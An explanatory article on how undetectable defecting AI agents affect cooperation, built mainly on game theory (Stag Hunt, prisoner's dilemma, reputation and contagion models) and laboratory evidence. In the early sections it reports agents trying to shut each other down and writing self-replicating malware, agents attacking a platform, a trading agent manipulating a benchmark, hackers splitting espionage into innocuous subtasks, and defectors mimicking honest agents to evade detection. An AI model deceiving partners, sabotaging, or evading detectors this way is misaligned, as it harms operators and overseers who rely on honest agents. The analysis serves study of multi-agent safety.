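# How undetectable defectors among AI agents affect cooperation in multi-agent systems

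## Hidden defectors and the two kinds of harm they do

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as sending messages, running other software and placing orders. A multi-agent system is a group of agents whose actions affect one another's results. Suppose a machine manufacturer, two parts suppliers and a freight carrier each deploy an agent, and the four agents must agree on a delivery schedule for a new production line. One supplier has told its agent to let the schedule slip, because a late start would force the manufacturer to buy emergency stock from that supplier at a high price. The other firms cannot read these instructions. The agent answers every message promptly and accepts reasonable requests, but it often quotes lead times that are a few days too short.

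MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on game theory define a player's *type* as its private information. For an AI agent, this means a private objective or a fixed way of behaving. An agent faces *type uncertainty* when it does not know its counterpart's type and can at best assign a probability to each possibility. A *hidden defector* is an agent that appears cooperative while it pursues an objective harmful to the group, like the supplier's agent above. An *honest agent* is one with no hidden harmful objective, even if it stops cooperating. For example, the carrier's agent may begin to hold back truck capacity after two missed pickups, and from outside it will then look rather like a hidden defector. Treating an honest agent as a hidden defector is a *false accusation*.

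The example deliberately involves several firms. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers only agents that a single organisation configures and deploys, and leaves to future work the case where separate organisations deploy agents with possibly adversarial aims. A single organisation can check what it told each agent, but this is of limited help because a harmful objective can also come from sources other than instructions.

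### How an agent becomes a hidden defector

The supplier's agent defects because its operator told it to. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents acting for different people may have an incentive to deceive each other because those people want different things. The operator need not intend sabotage. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic put several of its Claude agents into a shared codebase with slightly different goals, such as converting the code to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut each other down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware.

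An outsider can also take over an agent that began as honest. Hammond and colleagues note that attackers may extract private information from an agent or steer it into actions that its owner would reject. The owner then knows no more about the takeover than anyone else, so its sincere assurances are weak evidence that the agent is still honest. In a related case that falls outside the definition, Anderson describes a hacking group that split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and gave them to Claude sub-agents. By that account, the sub-agents lacked information about the larger campaign, so even a perfect test of each one's objective might have found nothing wrong.

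Training is the remaining source, and it can produce harmful behaviour that nobody wanted. Hammond and colleagues cite an agent trained to maximise trading profit that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled the rest of the market. Anderson adds that harmful aims can arise during a task and spread between agents, as he thinks happened among the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. This fits poorly with textbook models, in which a player's type stays fixed once the game begins. It also means that copies of one model may become harmful together, so discovering one defector should raise the probability that the other copies are defectors too.

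### What "undetectable" can mean

Sometimes nobody sees the defection. The supplier's agent might, for example, pass the carrier's prices to a rival through an unmonitored channel. The other agents then receive no evidence, so their estimate of the probability that it is a defector does not change. Technical progress will not necessarily solve this problem, since Hammond and colleagues cite attacks that observers of an agent's behaviour cannot detect, and concealment that cannot be detected even by inspecting the model itself.

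In other cases everyone sees the act, but it could be an honest error. *Who's the Mole?* (2025) describes a malicious agent in a group asked to solve a coding problem. The agent shifts the discussion to a related but irrelevant subtask, which the others then elaborate. Honest agents also wander off the point. Suspicion can grow slowly on such evidence. Suppose the carrier's agent starts with a 10% probability that the supplier's agent is a defector, and that defectors quote a wrong lead time 40% of the time and honest agents 20%, independently on each occasion. One wrong quote raises the probability to 18%, two in a row to 31%, and three in a row to 47%, so after three consecutive errors the agent is still slightly more likely to be honest than not. If the defector cuts its error rate to 20%, its quotes carry no information about its type. Copying cooperative behaviour so that observation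 does not separate defectors from honest agents is called *mimicry*. A defector that does this causes less damage per week but can continue for longer.

A defection can also be obvious but happen too late for the others to respond. Suppose the supplier's agent cooperates fully for three months, then cancels its delivery on the morning the production line is due to start, after the other firms have paid for trucks and staff. Every firm now knows with near certainty that the agent is a defector. This knowledge can't help the current project, though it may be valuable if the same firms meet again and can recognise each other.

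These cases need different defences. Longer records help distinguish a saboteur from an unlucky supplier, but they don't help with the leaked prices, and they help little against an agent that does harm only once.

### Three games

Most research on the subject uses small games, and the choice of game largely settles what an experiment can reveal about distrust.

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In this example, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. A player earns more by defecting whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). Mutual defection is therefore a Nash equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains as an outcome where no player would have gained by changing its move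 alone. The two players earn a total of 2, but would have earned 6 if both had cooperated. An honest agent that defects here may be guarding against a hidden defector or trying to earn the 5, and its move alone does not show which.

The *Stag Hunt* removes that temptation. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) uses a four-player version. Each player earns 10 if all four hunt stag. A player that hunts hare earns 3 whatever the others do, and a player that hunts stag while anyone else hunts hare earns 0. A player that cares only about these payoffs would therefore hunt hare only to protect itself in case another player does. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff if the chance that all three others will do so exceeds 30%. *Cheap talk*, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs, can help honest agents settle on stag. But a *Byzantine agent*, computer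 scientists' term for a participant that may deviate arbitrarily from the agreed behaviour, can make the same promise to hunt stag as honest agents do and then hunt hare.

In shared-resource problems, the harm from a defector can build over time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the tragedy of the commons as the overuse, and eventual collapse, of a resource to which everyone has free access. For example, if a lake holds 80 tonnes of fish and whatever remains after each season doubles, up to a ceiling of 80, four agents can take 10 tonnes each per season indefinitely. If one of them takes 20, the stock falls to 60 by the second season and 20 by the third, which is too little for the usual catch. If the other three respond by taking 20 as well, the lake is empty a season earlier. Hammond and colleagues report that when one agent begins to over-exploit a resource, others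 often take more too. They also cite tests from 2024 of 15 language models on shared fisheries, pastures and pollution limits, in which even the best models prevented collapse only 54% of the time. Agents can therefore ruin a commons without any saboteur, so an experiment that adds one needs a comparison group that has none.

A *Bayesian game* adds uncertainty about players' types to any of these games. John Harsanyi worked out the theory in 1967, in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players*. Chance first draws a type for each player with known probabilities. Each player sees only its own type, and then all choose their actions. A strategy lists what a player would do as each type it might be, and in equilibrium every type's action is the best reply to the others' strategies, weighted by the probability of each type. The simplest type to add is a *commitment type*,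 a player that always takes the same action whatever the others do. In the four-player Stag Hunt, each player might have an independent 20% chance of being a type that always hunts hare. If all honest players hunt stag, an honest player finds three willing partners with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, and earns 5.1 on average, more than the 3 from hunting hare. At 40%, the average from hunting stag falls to 2.2, and hare is better. Hare becomes the better choice when the chance exceeds about one in three, or about one in eight in a group of ten with the same payoffs. Even at 20%, however, it is also an equilibrium for every honest player to hunt hare, because nobody gains by hunting stag alone. The theory thus shows when cooperation is possible, but not whether it will happen. It also assumes that the players know the probabilities, and agents from firms that have never dealt with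 each other mostly do not.

### Direct damage and induced withdrawal

*Direct damage* is the loss that a defector's own actions cause while everyone else behaves as before. *Induced withdrawal* is the further loss caused when honest agents stop cooperating or take *self-protective actions*, which reduce an agent's exposure to others but worsen the joint result. For example, the manufacturer's agent orders spare parts it will probably never need, and the carrier's agent stops sharing its timetable.

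W₀ is the group's result without a defector, W₁ is its result with a defector while the honest agents carry on unchanged, and W₂ is its result once the honest agents respond. Direct damage is W₀ − W₁, and induced withdrawal is W₁ − W₂. For example, suppose there are two groups of four in which every cooperating agent adds 10. In group A, the defector adds nothing and destroys 5, and two of the three honest agents then withdraw to safe work worth only 3 each. In group B, the defector destroys 19 and the honest agents carry on.

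| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No defector (W₀) | 40 | 40 |
| Defector, others unchanged (W₁) | 25 | 11 |
| Defector, others respond (W₂) | 11 | 11 |
| Direct damage | 15 | 29 |
| Induced withdrawal | 14 | 0 |

The group's total falls from 40 to 11 in both cases, so reporting only the total doesn't distinguish them. But almost half of the loss in group A comes from the honest agents' own caution, while group B needs some way to limit what a single agent can destroy. W₁ rarely occurs naturally, because real agents respond to what they see. Researchers have to construct it, for instance by replaying the honest agents' moves from a run without a defector. A run with no defector and only a warning that there might be one is also useful, because any loss in it must come from the warning.

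Withdrawal can do harm even where nobody has cheated. Hammond and colleagues use the economist George Akerlof's example of the used-car market, in which buyers who cannot trust a seller's description of a car do not buy it, even if the car is good. Suppose that half the cars are good and worth 10,000 to a buyer, and half are bad and worth 4,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most 7,000. An owner who values a good car at 8,000 keeps it, so only bad cars remain on sale, and buyers who work this out will offer no more than 4,000. Each good car that goes unsold is a missed gain of 2,000.

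Withdrawal by honest agents does not always harm the group, though. If one agent in the Stag Hunt is certain to defect, three honest agents that persist with stag earn nothing and the group's total is 3. If they all switch to hare, the total rises to 12, so the "induced withdrawal" is minus 9. The rate at which all four agents hunt stag doesn't show what the honest agents chose, because it must be zero with such a defector present. El Mir and colleagues found that honest agents still chose stag half the time. Self-protection harms the group when the suspicion is false or when the remaining agents could still achieve something together. But it may also prevent leaks. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports experiments in which more trust between agents improved their collaboration but also made them leak more secrets. A guarded agent that finishes less work may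 therefore be protecting its owner from a breach, which a measure of finished work leaves out.

### Why detection matters so much

Hammond and colleagues argue that cooperation in many multi-agent systems depends on being able to detect adversarial actions and then avoid or sanction whoever took them. In their argument, detection lets honest agents choose their partners and deters defection, since an agent that expects exclusion or a penalty has less to gain from cheating. Without detection, agents lose both protections. They conclude that undetectable attacks, if left unchecked, "could rapidly destabilise cooperation and coordination".

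The conclusion is plausible, but the technical results cited for it show only that such attacks are possible. Cooperation then collapses only if honest agents think a hidden defector is likely enough to worry about and respond by cooperating less. If they suspect nothing, they keep cooperating and the defector keeps exploiting them, so all the harm is direct. Some sanctions also work without anyone knowing whether an agent is a defector. For example, a contract that fines every late delivery, whatever the cause, gives a supplier less reason to delay, though it also fines honest suppliers for bad luck.

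A defector may have to do less harm to stay hidden. In one financial simulation that Hammond and colleagues describe, traders used spoofing, a tactic that misleads others about market conditions. They could adapt it to evade better and better detectors, but it became less effective as they did so. If that trade-off holds generally, an imperfect detector still protects the group because it forces the defector to behave more like an honest agent. It offers much less protection against an agent that can wait for one large opportunity and does not care about its reputation afterwards.

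## Theory of small groups that meet repeatedly

How much an honest agent should change its behaviour when it suspects a partner depends partly on whether it will meet the same partners again. In a single meeting, it has no record to consult and no later round in which to respond to a betrayal, so it can consider only the odds that a partner will defect.

### When caution pays in one meeting

Take the Stag Hunt again, with the same payoffs (10 for a successful hunt, 3 for hare, 0 for a failed hunt) but with n players. Suppose each counterpart is a defector with independent probability q, and every honest agent hunts stag. An honest agent has n − 1 counterparts, and the chance that all of them are honest is (1 − q)^(n−1). It should therefore cooperate only if

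10(1 − q)^(n−1) ≥ 3, or equivalently q ≤ 1 − 0.3^(1/(n−1)).

The limit on q is about 33% for four players, 12.5% for ten and 1.2% for a hundred. In each case, the agent should hold back once it expects roughly one defector among its counterparts (between 1.0 and 1.2), because a single defector ruins the hunt.

This strictness results as much from the project's requirements as from the defectors. If a group of ten needs only eight hunters, an honest agent can tolerate two defectors among its nine counterparts, and the limit rises from 12.5% to about 37%. Requiring fewer hunters than the group has may therefore help cooperation more than a better detector would. Both limits also assume that each counterpart is honest or a defector independently of the others. If the counterparts are instead all copies of one model, and are either all honest or all defectors, the chance of success is 1 − q,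 and cooperation is worthwhile up to a q of 70% in a group of any size.

An honest agent must also allow for the chance that other honest agents will hold back out of suspicion. With four players and q at 20%, hunting stag stops being the better choice once each honest agent holds back more than about 16% of the time, even for no good reason. Suspicion can therefore spread through a group without any change in the number of defectors.

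If someone warns ten agents that each counterpart has a 15% chance of being a defector, hunting stag is worth 10 × 0.85⁹, or 2.3, to each honest agent, so they all hunt hare. If the warning is accurate, about one such group in five contains no defector. That group earns 30 when it could have earned 100, and the whole loss is due to induced withdrawal. The agents still made the right choice given what they knew, because the hunt would have failed in the other four groups out of five.

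### What a record of behaviour reveals

Repeated meetings give an honest agent evidence about whether its partner is a defector. Suppose it starts with a 10% suspicion, or odds of 1 to 9, and knows that defectors defect in 10% of rounds while honest agents defect by mistake in 5%. Under Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies its old odds by how much more likely the observation is from a defector than from an honest agent. A defection is twice as likely from a defector, so observing one raises the odds to 2 to 9, a suspicion of about 18%.

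Each cooperative round also provides weak evidence, multiplying the odds by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. Three defections in twenty rounds therefore multiply the odds by 2³ × 0.947¹⁷, or 3.2, and suspicion rises from 10% to only 26%. One defection in twenty rounds lowers it from 10% to about 7%, because an honest agent makes one error in twenty rounds on average.

A group that acts on such evidence will make many false accusations. For example, a rule that excludes any agent with three or more defections in twenty rounds removes 32% of the defectors and about 7.5% of the honest agents. Among 1,000 agents, of which 100 are defectors, it removes roughly 32 defectors and 68 honest agents. A stricter standard of proof would spare more honest agents but leave more defectors in place.

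The harm a mimic can do depends on how long the relationship lasts. The table shows approximate averages for defectors with different defection rates, assuming that honest agents err 5% of the time and that the group excludes a partner once its suspicion of that partner rises from 10% to 95%. "Extra" defections are those beyond the number an honest agent would make by error.

| Defection rate | Rounds until exclusion | Extra defections before exclusion | Extra defections in a 100-round relationship |
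|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 37 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 15% | 73 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 10% | 250 | 12.4 | 5.0 |
| 7% | 1,370 | 27.3 | 2.0 |

A defector that mimics honest agents more closely does less harm per round, but the evidence per round falls faster. When the defection rate falls from 15% to 10%, the extra harm per round halves, but the time needed to identify the defector more than triples. In a relationship of 100 rounds, close mimicry protects the group because the relationship ends before much harm adds up. Over thousands of rounds, the defector that mimics most closely does the most damage. These results assume that every defection does the same harm and that the honest agents know both the defector's rate and the baseline rate, which they would have to learn.

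### How a small chance of reciprocity sustains cooperation

In the Stag Hunt, doubt about types can only discourage cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma it can have the opposite effect.

Suppose two selfish players know that they will play exactly N rounds. In the last round, each does better by defecting, since no later round remains in which to be punished. Both will therefore defect in the last round whatever happened earlier, so cooperation in the round before can't be rewarded, and both defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. People in experiments mostly don't behave like this, and Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that even selfish and fully rational players need not, if one of them has a little doubt about the other.

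The earlier prisoner's dilemma can illustrate their argument if we rescale its payoffs so that each player gets 0 for mutual defection and 1 for mutual cooperation. A lone defector then gets 2 and its victim loses 0.5. The players are Row and Column. Column thinks there is a 10% chance that Row can play only *tit-for-tat*, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move, and a 90% chance that Row is selfish.

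If Row ever makes a move that tit-for-tat would not make, both players know that Row is selfish. The backward argument then applies, so both defect for the rest of the game and earn nothing more.

Column can always cooperate until Row defects and then defect for good. With n rounds left, this strategy earns n if Row plays tit-for-tat and loses at most 0.5 if Row is selfish. Its average payoff is at least 0.1n − 0.5, so it is well worth trying in a long game. Column's equilibrium strategy must earn at least as much.

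A selfish Row can share in this gain by imitating tit-for-tat, because its total then stays within 2.5 of Column's. If Row defects after Column has cooperated, it gets at most 2 in that round and nothing afterwards. If Row cooperates, it loses at most 0.5 in that round and gets at least 0.1(n − 2) − 3.5 from later rounds, so cooperation is better whenever more than 62 rounds remain.

So for most of a long game, a selfish Row behaves exactly like tit-for-tat. Column learns nothing from watching it and still puts the chance of a reciprocator at 10%. Kreps and colleagues also consider the equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. With the payoffs used here, neither player defects in these equilibria while more than 63 rounds remain. This number does not depend on the length of the game, so a game of 1,000 rounds has at least 937 cooperative ones. If the chance of a reciprocator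 is 1%, cooperation is guaranteed only while more than 603 rounds remain. These bounds are loose: in one example from the paper, Row is certain to play tit-for-tat, so defection should be expected only in the last round, but the formula allows it in the last ten.

The selfish Row looks much like a hidden defector, since it intends to betray its partner eventually. But it hides this by actually cooperating, and the two players collect nearly all the available gains before the betrayal. Uncertainty helps in this game because the players would otherwise have defected from the start. In games where agents would otherwise have cooperated, such as the Stag Hunt, a small chance of a bad type can only reduce cooperation.

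Whether doubt about a partner sustains cooperation depends on what kind of player the partner might be. If the partner might be one that always cooperates, a selfish player has no reason not to defect. Kreps and colleagues also consider a partner who may prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting the other player. This doubt sustains cooperation only if each player has it about the other, and even then mutual defection remains a possible equilibrium. A player with this preference is in a Stag Hunt and cooperates only if it expects the other to.

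The paper also shows that cooperation continues until near the end even if Column has found out that Row is selfish, provided Row is not sure that Column knows. Row keeps up its imitation in the hope that Column believes it, and Column acts as if it did because it benefits from the pretence. An agent that has privately identified a defector may therefore have good reason to keep quiet, which would leave third parties without a warning.

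### Tests with people

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andreoni and Miller, 1993) tested this theory directly. *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) describes the design. Every subject made 200 choices under one of four conditions. "Partners" played 20 games of ten rounds each, with the same opponent throughout a game. "Strangers" played 200 single rounds and so could not build a reputation. The other two conditions were the same as Partners, except that the opponent had a 50% chance in one, and a 0.1% chance in the other, of being a computer that played tit-for-tat.

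Cooperation was highest when subjects were likely to face the computer, and lowest among Strangers. By the end of the session, more than 60% of choices in the first round of a game were cooperative in every condition except Strangers. In those conditions, the rate stayed above 50% for at least six rounds and fell below 10% in the tenth. Among Strangers it was below 30% in the last ten rounds. The theory predicts roughly this pattern of early cooperation and late betrayal. Among Partners and in the 50% condition, cooperation also lasted longer as subjects gained experience. The first defection came on average before round two in the first game and after round five in the last.

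The 0.1% condition did not differ significantly from Partners, probably because subjects already believed that some human opponents would reciprocate, and such a small chance of meeting the computer could not change that belief. The belief seems to have been correct. Andreoni and Miller call the willingness to cooperate that people bring to the laboratory "homemade altruism," and it persisted among Strangers, who had nothing to gain from it. *Altruism in Experiments* (Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund, 2007) reports that about 20% of subjects had to be actual altruists to explain the 1993 data. Nobody knows the corresponding share for a mixed population of AI agents, and it could change whenever a developer releases a new model.

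In a later experiment by Cox and others (2015, summarised by Embrey and colleagues), the player who moved first could see how the second mover had behaved in an earlier experiment. This should have reduced the doubt that sustains cooperation in the reputation theory, yet cooperation rose. In a study by Mao and others, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. First defections came in progressively earlier rounds, until the timing mostly settled by the end of the first week. About 40% of the subjects never defected first, even when this considerably reduced their payoffs. People's cooperation thus seems to rest partly on strategic calculation and partly on decency, in proportions that vary with the game.

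The computer in the 1993 experiment was a reciprocator, so its results show how people respond to the hope that a partner will reciprocate. An experiment by Hauk and Nagel comes closer to testing how people protect themselves. As Embrey and colleagues report it, subjects could decline to play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and take a sure payment worth more than mutual defection. Those who chose to play cooperated much more than subjects who had no exit. When the experimenters also counted refusals, however, overall cooperation was no higher than without an exit if one side could choose whether to play, and significantly lower if both sides had to agree. An observer who looked only at the games that were played would have wrongly concluded that the exit option increased overall cooperation.

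### Raising the stakes slowly

Honest partners can limit the harm from a betrayal by risking little at first. A bank may give a new customer a small overdraft and raise the limit as the customer repays, but a dishonest customer can repay small sums too.

Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, analyse a simple version. In each round, a principal chooses a level of trust between 0 and 1, and an agent then cooperates or betrays. Cooperation benefits both in proportion to the level of trust. If the agent betrays, the relationship ends, and the agent gains and the principal loses in proportion to that level. The agent's type is the size of its gain from betrayal. "Good" types value lasting cooperation at full trust more than this gain, while "bad" types will eventually betray.

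For a numerical case, let cooperation at full trust pay 1 per round, and let a payoff one round later count for 90% as much. Lasting cooperation at full trust is then worth 10. Take a bad type that would gain 15 from a betrayal at full trust. If the level is α now and α′ in the next round, it prefers to betray at once only if

15α ≥ α + 0.9 × 15α′.

The right-hand side is what the agent gets by cooperating now and betraying one round later. The condition holds only if α′ exceeds α by at most 3.7%. If the stakes rise faster, the agent waits to betray. A principal that starts at a tenth of full trust and wants bad types to reveal themselves early therefore needs about 63 rounds to reach full trust.

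A defector with more to gain from betrayal is easier to expose. If betrayal would bring in 30, the level can rise by 7.4% per round and reaches its maximum in about 32 rounds. If it would bring in only 11, barely more than cooperation is worth, the level can rise by only 1% per round and takes roughly 230 rounds to reach its maximum. Hua and Watson point out that, in general, types with larger gains from betrayal are in effect less patient.

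This kind of caution reduces what honest partners gain from cooperating. On the 63-round schedule, two partners that never betray each other earn about 1.5 in present value, whereas immediate full trust would have given them 10. The loss is a form of induced withdrawal, and it occurs even though neither partner is a defector. Whether the caution is worthwhile depends on how likely a bad type is and how much the principal would lose to one.

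After an agent has passed a few small tests, the principal is tempted to move straight to high stakes. A bad agent that foresees this will pass the small tests and wait. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, therefore looked for a plan that partners would not want to revise along the way, in a model where each is unsure of the other. The plan that meets this condition starts small. Stakes rise faster, and good and bad types separate sooner, than when only one side is in doubt, presumably because a bad type that waits may be betrayed first. *Starting Small and Commitment*, also by Watson, studies the most efficient equilibria instead. In these, the types separate quickly, and good types can reach cooperation however pessimistic they are about each other at the start. This suggests an advantage for software agents, because their operators could fix the schedule of stakes in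 advance and prevent the agents from revising it.

Laboratory evidence broadly supports gradualism. *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016) let subjects divide the stakes of a prisoner's dilemma between two rounds. Hua and Watson report that the subjects used small first rounds to achieve cooperation. Hua and Watson also cite an experiment by Kartal and others in which people who were very uncertain about their partners built trust when they could start with low stakes.

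These models depend on the defector being impatient, though. A pure saboteur gains nothing from cooperation and only wants to do as much harm as possible. If it discounts the future by 10% per round, the stakes can rise by up to 11% per round before it prefers to wait, and if it discounts by 1%, they can rise by about 1%. A saboteur that doesn't discount at all will wait through any rising schedule, however slow, and strike when the stakes are highest, so small stakes protect the group only while they stay small.

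### When bad prospects elsewhere keep partners honest

So far, each player has had to keep the same partner. If players can leave, a cheat can take its winnings and start again with someone who doesn't know its history. Ghosh and Ray (1996), in *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, studied this problem in a community where players meet at random, know nothing of each other's past, and decide after each round whether to stay together. Some players are myopic and care only about the current round, while the others are patient enough that they could cooperate.

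Suppose each player in an established partnership earns 3 per round, and a lone defector earns 5. If every new partner cooperated fully from the start, a patient player could cheat, leave, and earn 5 every round. Suppose instead that new partners play their first round for a tenth of the usual stakes. A player that cheats in every full-stakes round must then play a low-stakes round with each new partner, so it alternates between earning 0.3 and 5. That averages 2.65 per round, so it does better to stay with one partner and cooperate.

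The test deters cheating only if patient players are willing to impose it on new partners. If everyone were known to be patient, two new partners could agree to skip the test, since neither would have anything to fear from the other. Others would do the same, and cheating would again go unpunished. Myopic players give new partners a reason to insist on the test, because fully trusting a stranger becomes risky. They also make any stranger a worse prospect than a proven partner. Myopic players therefore help good partnerships last, though patient players still have to go through the test and lose something to the myopic ones they meet.

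An earlier version of the paper by Ghosh and Ray finds that increasing the number of patient members in a community affects cooperation very differently from making the patient members more patient. The logic of the entry fee suggests a reason. When more strangers are patient, leaving a partner is less of a loss, whereas greater patience makes an existing partnership more valuable. By the same reasoning, a programme that removed some bad agents from a market could weaken the discipline on those that remained. However, the test screens out only the short-sighted, so a patient hidden defector would pass it.

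### Assumptions that AI agents may not meet

Kreps and colleagues assume that each player remembers its own moves and learns exactly what the other did. Agents that share work often see only a result, such as a late delivery, and must guess what the other agent did. If an observer in the Bayesian example above misreads one round in ten, an honest agent appears to defect in 14% of rounds and the defector in 18%. A single apparent defection then raises suspicion from 10% to 12.5%, compared with 18% when the observer sees moves clearly. The time needed to reach 95% suspicion grows from about 250 rounds to about 830.

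The models also require each partner to remain the same agent throughout. An operator that can rename its agent can discard a bad record. It may be as troublesome if the name stays and the agent changes, because the operator swaps the underlying model or an attacker takes it over. If an honest agent has a 1% chance per round of turning into the 90%-cooperative defector from the earlier example, then even after an endless run of cooperative rounds, its partner's estimate of the probability that it is a defector settles at 19%, nearly twice the initial 10%. If the chance is 0.1% per round, the estimate settles at 1.9%. An agent in such a setting can never earn full trust through good behaviour alone, because it may have changed since it built up its record.

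A long horizon is perhaps the hardest condition to judge. With a 10% chance of a reciprocator, the guarantee worked out above doesn't cover relationships of 63 rounds or fewer, and many agents may deal with each other only a handful of times. People cooperated in ten-round games anyway, but less in shorter ones. In four-round games that Embrey and colleagues describe, cooperation was at 20% after ten games. In a large population of strangers, even patient players may be unable to single out and punish defectors. But agents often don't know when their dealings will end, which can help. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that very slight doubt about the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible, even without doubt about types.

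Speed may also help AI agents cooperate. In a study by Friedman and Oprea, summarised by Embrey and colleagues, cooperation rose sharply when people could change their moves at any moment instead of waiting for the next round. A first defector gains little if its partner can respond almost at once. Software can respond faster than any person, but this helps only if it can detect the defection and if the first defection does not already do all the harm.

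## Theory of large populations of strangers

In a marketplace with thousands of agents, two that deal with each other today may never meet again, so cooperation can survive only if other agents respond to a betrayal on the victim's behalf.

### Contagion

Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) and a 1994 paper by Glenn Ellison showed how agents can sustain cooperation even when they can't recognise each other. Agents are paired at random each round to play the prisoner's dilemma. As Deb and González-Díaz (2019) describe the strategy, each agent sees only its own games and, once a partner defects against it, defects against everyone it meets from then on. A first defection therefore spreads until it comes back to whoever started it. If all the agents are patient and follow this rule, the prospect of a general collapse deters them from ever defecting.

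The agents must also be willing to carry out the threat. An agent that has just met a defection may prefer to keep cooperating, because this slows the collapse of cooperation. A harsher punishment deters the first defection better, but it also gives agents more reason not to pass the defection on. Northwestern University's *Lecture 16* (2023) describes Ellison's solution, which is to moderate the punishment. If agents are patient enough, some intermediate severity deters the first defection and still leaves them willing to punish.

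Suppose that 1,024 agents follow the contagion rule and one of them is a commitment type that always defects. After the first round, the commitment type and its partner are both defectors. Each defector can convert at most one partner per round, so the number of defectors can at most double each round. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, defection can reach everyone in as few as ten rounds. With random pairing it takes slightly longer, because some defectors meet each other and convert nobody. On average, about 650 agents defect after ten rounds and nearly all 1,024 after thirteen.

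Almost all of this loss comes from induced withdrawal. With the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 when only one defects), the 512 pairs earn 3,072 per round if everyone cooperates. If one agent defects and the others keep cooperating, they earn 3,071. Once defection has spread to everyone, they earn 1,024. Of the 2,048 lost per round, the first defection directly causes 1 and induced withdrawal causes 2,047.

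*A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) quotes Ellison's own acknowledgement that a single "crazy" player who always defects would ruin the scheme, and that in large populations the assumption of universal rationality may be "both very important to the conclusions and fairly implausible". If each of the 1,024 agents has an independent 0.1% chance of being a committed defector, there is a 64% chance of at least one. Agents also stop cooperating before the contagion reaches them. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) explains that a small share of committed agents destabilises these equilibria because even an agent that has met no defection for a long time will think it likely that the contagion has already begun, and it then gains little by continuing to cooperate.

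### When nobody knows whom they face

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that no strategy, however gentle or clever, can solve this problem in a large enough anonymous population. In their model, every player is either a commitment type or rational, meaning it maximises its own payoff over time.

Anonymity here means that a player's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others take each action. Random matching satisfies this if players must act before they learn who their partner is. The theorem holds even if everyone can see afterwards who defected in every round. Players cannot use this record to punish a defector, because they cannot single one out for worse treatment.

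The theorem needs the number of commitment types to have a *smooth* distribution, which roughly means that n of them are as likely as n + 1. Let Δ be the total variation distance between the distribution of their number among a rational player's counterparts and the same distribution shifted up by one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. The distribution is smooth if Δ tends to zero as the population grows. This holds if each player is independently a commitment type with the same fixed probability. It fails if everyone knows the exact number, because Δ is then 1.

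The action of the commitment types must also be *pairwise dominant*, meaning that whenever one player takes it and another does not, the player who takes it earns more by at least some fixed amount c > 0. Defection in the prisoner's dilemma meets this condition. With the payoffs above, if a share p of the population cooperates, a defector earns 1 + 4p on average and a cooperator earns 3p, so the defector always earns at least 1 more.

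The proof compares a rational player with a commitment type:

1. Suppose that n of a rational player's counterparts are commitment types, and that this player switches to always defecting. The population now behaves exactly as it would have if there had been n + 1 commitment types from the start. The switcher therefore earns what a commitment type earns in that case.
2. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, raising the number of commitment types by one changes the expected payoff by at most Δ. The switcher therefore earns at least the average equilibrium payoff of a commitment type, minus Δ.
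3. In equilibrium the switch can't be profitable, so rational players already earn at least that much.
4. By pairwise dominance, however, a commitment type earns at least c more than a rational player in every round in which the rational player cooperates. If rational players cooperate in a share γ of rounds, they fall behind by at least cγ.
5. Both can be true only if cγ is no larger than Δ. With an allowance for the case where there are no commitment types at all, this gives γ ≤ Δ(1 + c)/c.

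The first two steps explain why nobody can deter a single player from defecting. In a population of 1,000 where each player has a 10% chance of being a commitment type, the number of commitment types usually lies between 90 and 110. A group that withdrew cooperation whenever it counted more than 100 defectors would do so almost half the time, even if no rational player defected. If the group instead tolerates ordinary variation in the number, it also tolerates one more defector.

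For the payoffs used here, c is about 0.2 after scaling, so rational players can cooperate in at most a fraction of about 6Δ of rounds. The table lists the resulting limits.

| Population | Limit if 10% are commitment types on average | Limit if 1% are |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | none |
| 100 | 77% | none |
| 1,000 | 25% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 24% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 2.4% |

The theorem's upper limit on cooperation is therefore much less strict for a thousand agents than for a million, although actual cooperation may fall below it. The limit doesn't depend on how much players value the future, so greater patience, the usual remedy in repeated games, does not raise it.

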